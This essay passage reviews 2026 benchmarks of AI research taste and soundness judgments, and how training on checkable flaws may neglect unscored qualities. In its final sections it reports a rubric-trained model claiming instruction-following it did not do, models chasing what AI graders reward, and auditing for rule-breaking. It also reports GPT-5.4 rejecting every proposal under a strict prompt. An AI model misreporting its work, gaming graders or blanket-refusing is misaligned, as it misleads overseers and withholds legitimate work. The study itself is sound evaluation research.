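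Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark for this in *TASTE* (August 2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 human-written proposals from an Anthropic research fellowship and infer questions that might have motivated them. After discarding poor questions and adding their own, they had 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four worked on each question. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their judgments of each set of three. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, which is short for a decision about months of work.

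To see whether discussion helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels together | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement was 53% before discussion, and discussion didn't raise it overall. Among strong-confidence judgments, it rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after, and only those made after discussion were clearly better than chance. That rise could be luck, because it is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. The gap between the original 53% and 68% reflects both discussion and the restriction to strong-confidence judgments.

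These figures give little reason to hope that critiques will reconcile raters. Two colleagues who discuss a proposal may well come to agree more with each other, but here they came no closer to agreeing with another pair who had discussed it separately. Recordings of the discussions suggest why. A language model sorted the causes of disagreement, and the last column of the table below adds what could settle each one.

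| Cause of disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings | 23% | An experiment, in many cases |
| Different weights for importance, practicality and novelty | 21% | Reasons, and perhaps nothing |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Finding that work |
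| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A more precise question |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

A critic could directly help with misreadings and unknown earlier work, which together make up 26%. The sceptics are right that the two largest categories cannot be checked quickly. Researchers who disagree about whether a technique will work can often find out later, but no experiment can show how much novelty should count against practicality.

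For the benchmark, the researchers kept only pairs of proposals that one person had scored at least two points apart and had strong confidence about after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

They estimated human accuracy on these pairs at 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures measure expert agreement on pairs chosen for being clear. On the original, unfiltered judgments, experts agreed only slightly more often than chance.

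The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored about 41%. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within five points of 50%. If all 19 models in the published comparison guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%. But pure luck is a less likely explanation for Fable 5's score because the model also improved when it had more time to reason, from 48% to 60% when it compared two proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them separately.

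Fable 5 did much better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall score, the model was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question, well below chance. Baig and colleagues found that this was likely because models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, even though the instructions they were given, like those for the human researchers, were not to. That consideration seemed to drive 42% of the models' written justifications for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the rest. When the team hid the question, models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

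Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both among the leading models on general tests of how well models carry out tasks independently. The benchmark is too small to rank individual models reliably.

The comparison with people isn't quite even, because people talked with a colleague before giving their labels, while each model worked alone. Still, strong general ability wasn't enough here, which counts against the optimists' hope that better models will be good critics of everything.

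### Reviewers' scores and real outcomes

Two other benchmarks test research judgment against different standards. *TASTE* uses the preferences of experienced researchers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judgments of whether a proposed experiment can properly test its hypothesis. The researchers started with 35,209 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference and kept 1,099 whose soundness reviewers largely agreed on, removing those with intermediate ratings. Reviewers had rated 641 of the kept papers as sound and 458 as unsound. A model extracted the proposal from each paper and left out the results.

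Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled each proposal as high or low in soundness. On average, they approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. When told to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved 19.9%, but the share of sound proposals they recognised fell from 91.8% to 36.2%.

The strict prompt mostly made the models less willing to approve proposals. The average of their accuracy on sound proposals and their accuracy on unsound ones was 58.9% with the ordinary prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 caught every unsound proposal under the strict prompt by rejecting all 1,099 proposals, much as a critic that always finds a reason to object would fail every text. Claude Opus 4.6's average rose from 62.7% to 69.3%, however, so the prompt can sometimes improve a model's judgment as well as make it more cautious.

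Some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes by the reviewers, who had read the finished papers. A disappointing result can make a sound design look poor. The researchers therefore had 12 specialists judge 327 proposals without the results, one specialist for each proposal. Against the specialists' labels, models wrongly approved 64.8% of the unsound proposals. This is lower than the rate against the reviewers' judgments, but still a strong lean towards approval.

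*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored a model's ideas by their results in practice, without using opinions. The model under test chose and described an experiment. Another model, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The first model then chose what to do next. The eight tasks came from AI research and development, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip.

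The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. To reach the same score, the human baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

| | TASTE | SoundnessBench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | Which of two proposals is better | Whether an experiment can test its hypothesis | Which experiment to run next |
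| Standard | Researchers' preferences | Reviewers' soundness scores | Score after the experiments |
| Feedback while working | None | None | Results of each experiment |
| Main result | Best model 60%, people 77% | 74.0% of unsound proposals approved | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the expert |

The striking contrast between the first and last columns doesn't prove that models are good at facts and bad at taste. The benchmarks tested different models, and TasteVal let a model learn from a failed experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed their tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, and gave every model a problem that someone had already chosen, so no model had to judge whether the problem deserved attention.

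Models may be weaker at choosing research questions than at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

TasteVal does weaken the sceptics' case in one respect. A reader of a proposal can only offer an opinion about which experiment would work best, but running the experiments replaces part of that opinion with a measurement. A claim that looks like a judgment call can become checkable if someone funds the test. For the county, a trial closure of one bridge could settle an argument about traffic that no amount of critique would settle.

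### Truth or shared preference

Baig and colleagues explain that for the tasks that are hardest to verify, human judgment has to serve as the standard, so they looked for cases where people agree. But agreement has two possible explanations. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher independently recognises it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability

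p² + (1 − p)².

The original agreement of 53% would correspond to a p of about 62%, so individual researchers could be right more often than they agree with each other. But the agreement rate would be the same if neither proposal were better and 62% of researchers simply shared a taste, so it can't show which is true.

Some evidence suggests that personal taste plays a part. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier judgments, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The ten researchers also came from only two organisations, a fellowship and a research centre, so they may share habits that other safety researchers don't.

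Other standards have the same ambiguity. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and measured how closely their proposals matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals followed the communities' broad directions but matched their concrete approaches far less closely. This measures whether a model anticipates what researchers will do, so a proposal for a promising idea that everyone neglected would score badly.

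How much this matters depends on the purpose. A model that reliably predicted experts' preferences could replace some of their routine feedback, which is the use Baig and colleagues have in mind. But it couldn't warn those experts about a mistake they all make. Someone would have to carry out both proposals in some of the pairs and compare the results to find such a mistake. This would test the researchers' expectations, but not their views about what is important.

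### The part that nobody scores

The cautious position accepts these limits by using model critics to find errors that someone can confirm and leaving questions of value to people. Anthropic makes a related argument for its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to correct known failures in a model, one at a time. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. On tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgment could let an agent's errors pass.

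Separating objective flaws from matters of taste makes sense when people are reading a text. Training complicates this separation because a model adapts to whatever earns a reward. Leike and colleagues warned that any quality evaluators neglect could suffer as a result. Whether it does depends on how it relates to the qualities they score.

Suppose a developer generates 16 drafts and keeps the one with the fewest checkable flaws. If scores follow a bell curve, that draft will average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in checkable quality. Its expected change in an unscored quality, such as the strength of its argument, is 1.8 standard deviations times the correlation between that quality and checkable quality.

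| Correlation | Expected change in the unscored quality |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | About half a standard deviation better |
| 0 | None |
| −0.3 | About half a standard deviation worse |

Careful drafts may well be careful in every respect, which would make the correlation positive. A word limit pushes it in the negative direction, because a model that has 200 words and loses marks for each missing detail will fit in more details and leave less room to explain which of them matter. Heavy training could also turn a positive correlation negative, once the model has made all the improvements that help with both.

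No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly by training a writer only on checkable flaws and having people judge everything else. The nearest evidence concerns rewards that favour whatever is easiest to see. For example, a model that Liu and Wang trained on a rubric claimed more often to have followed instructions while following fewer of them. The models used as judges in *TASTE* showed a similar imbalance, giving too much weight to whether a proposal answered its question, which is easier to assess than whether the research is worthwhile. Training models to follow instructions could explain this, but nobody has shown that it does.

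Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that in ordinary use OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't identify a cause, but it fits what we would expect if graders had rewarded the measurable part of the work.

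The evidence from TasteVal is more reassuring. Only the test score counted there, so models had a reason to break rules that the scoring program couldn't check. An AI auditor read the records of every run, and people confirmed what it flagged. It flagged none of the official submissions by four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But two other models monitored the exchanges during the work, and the rules were explicit. An auditor would have no such rule to cite against a writer that neglects the strength of its argument.

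Leaving the rest to people therefore works only if their judgments also affect training. People who only read the finished text may notice that its arguments have become weaker, but training doesn't reward the model for improving them. Adding their judgments to the reward, however, brings back the problems of noisy labels and divided taste. A modest safeguard is to collect human ratings of the unscored qualities, keep them out of training, and check whether those ratings fall as checkable flaws become less common.
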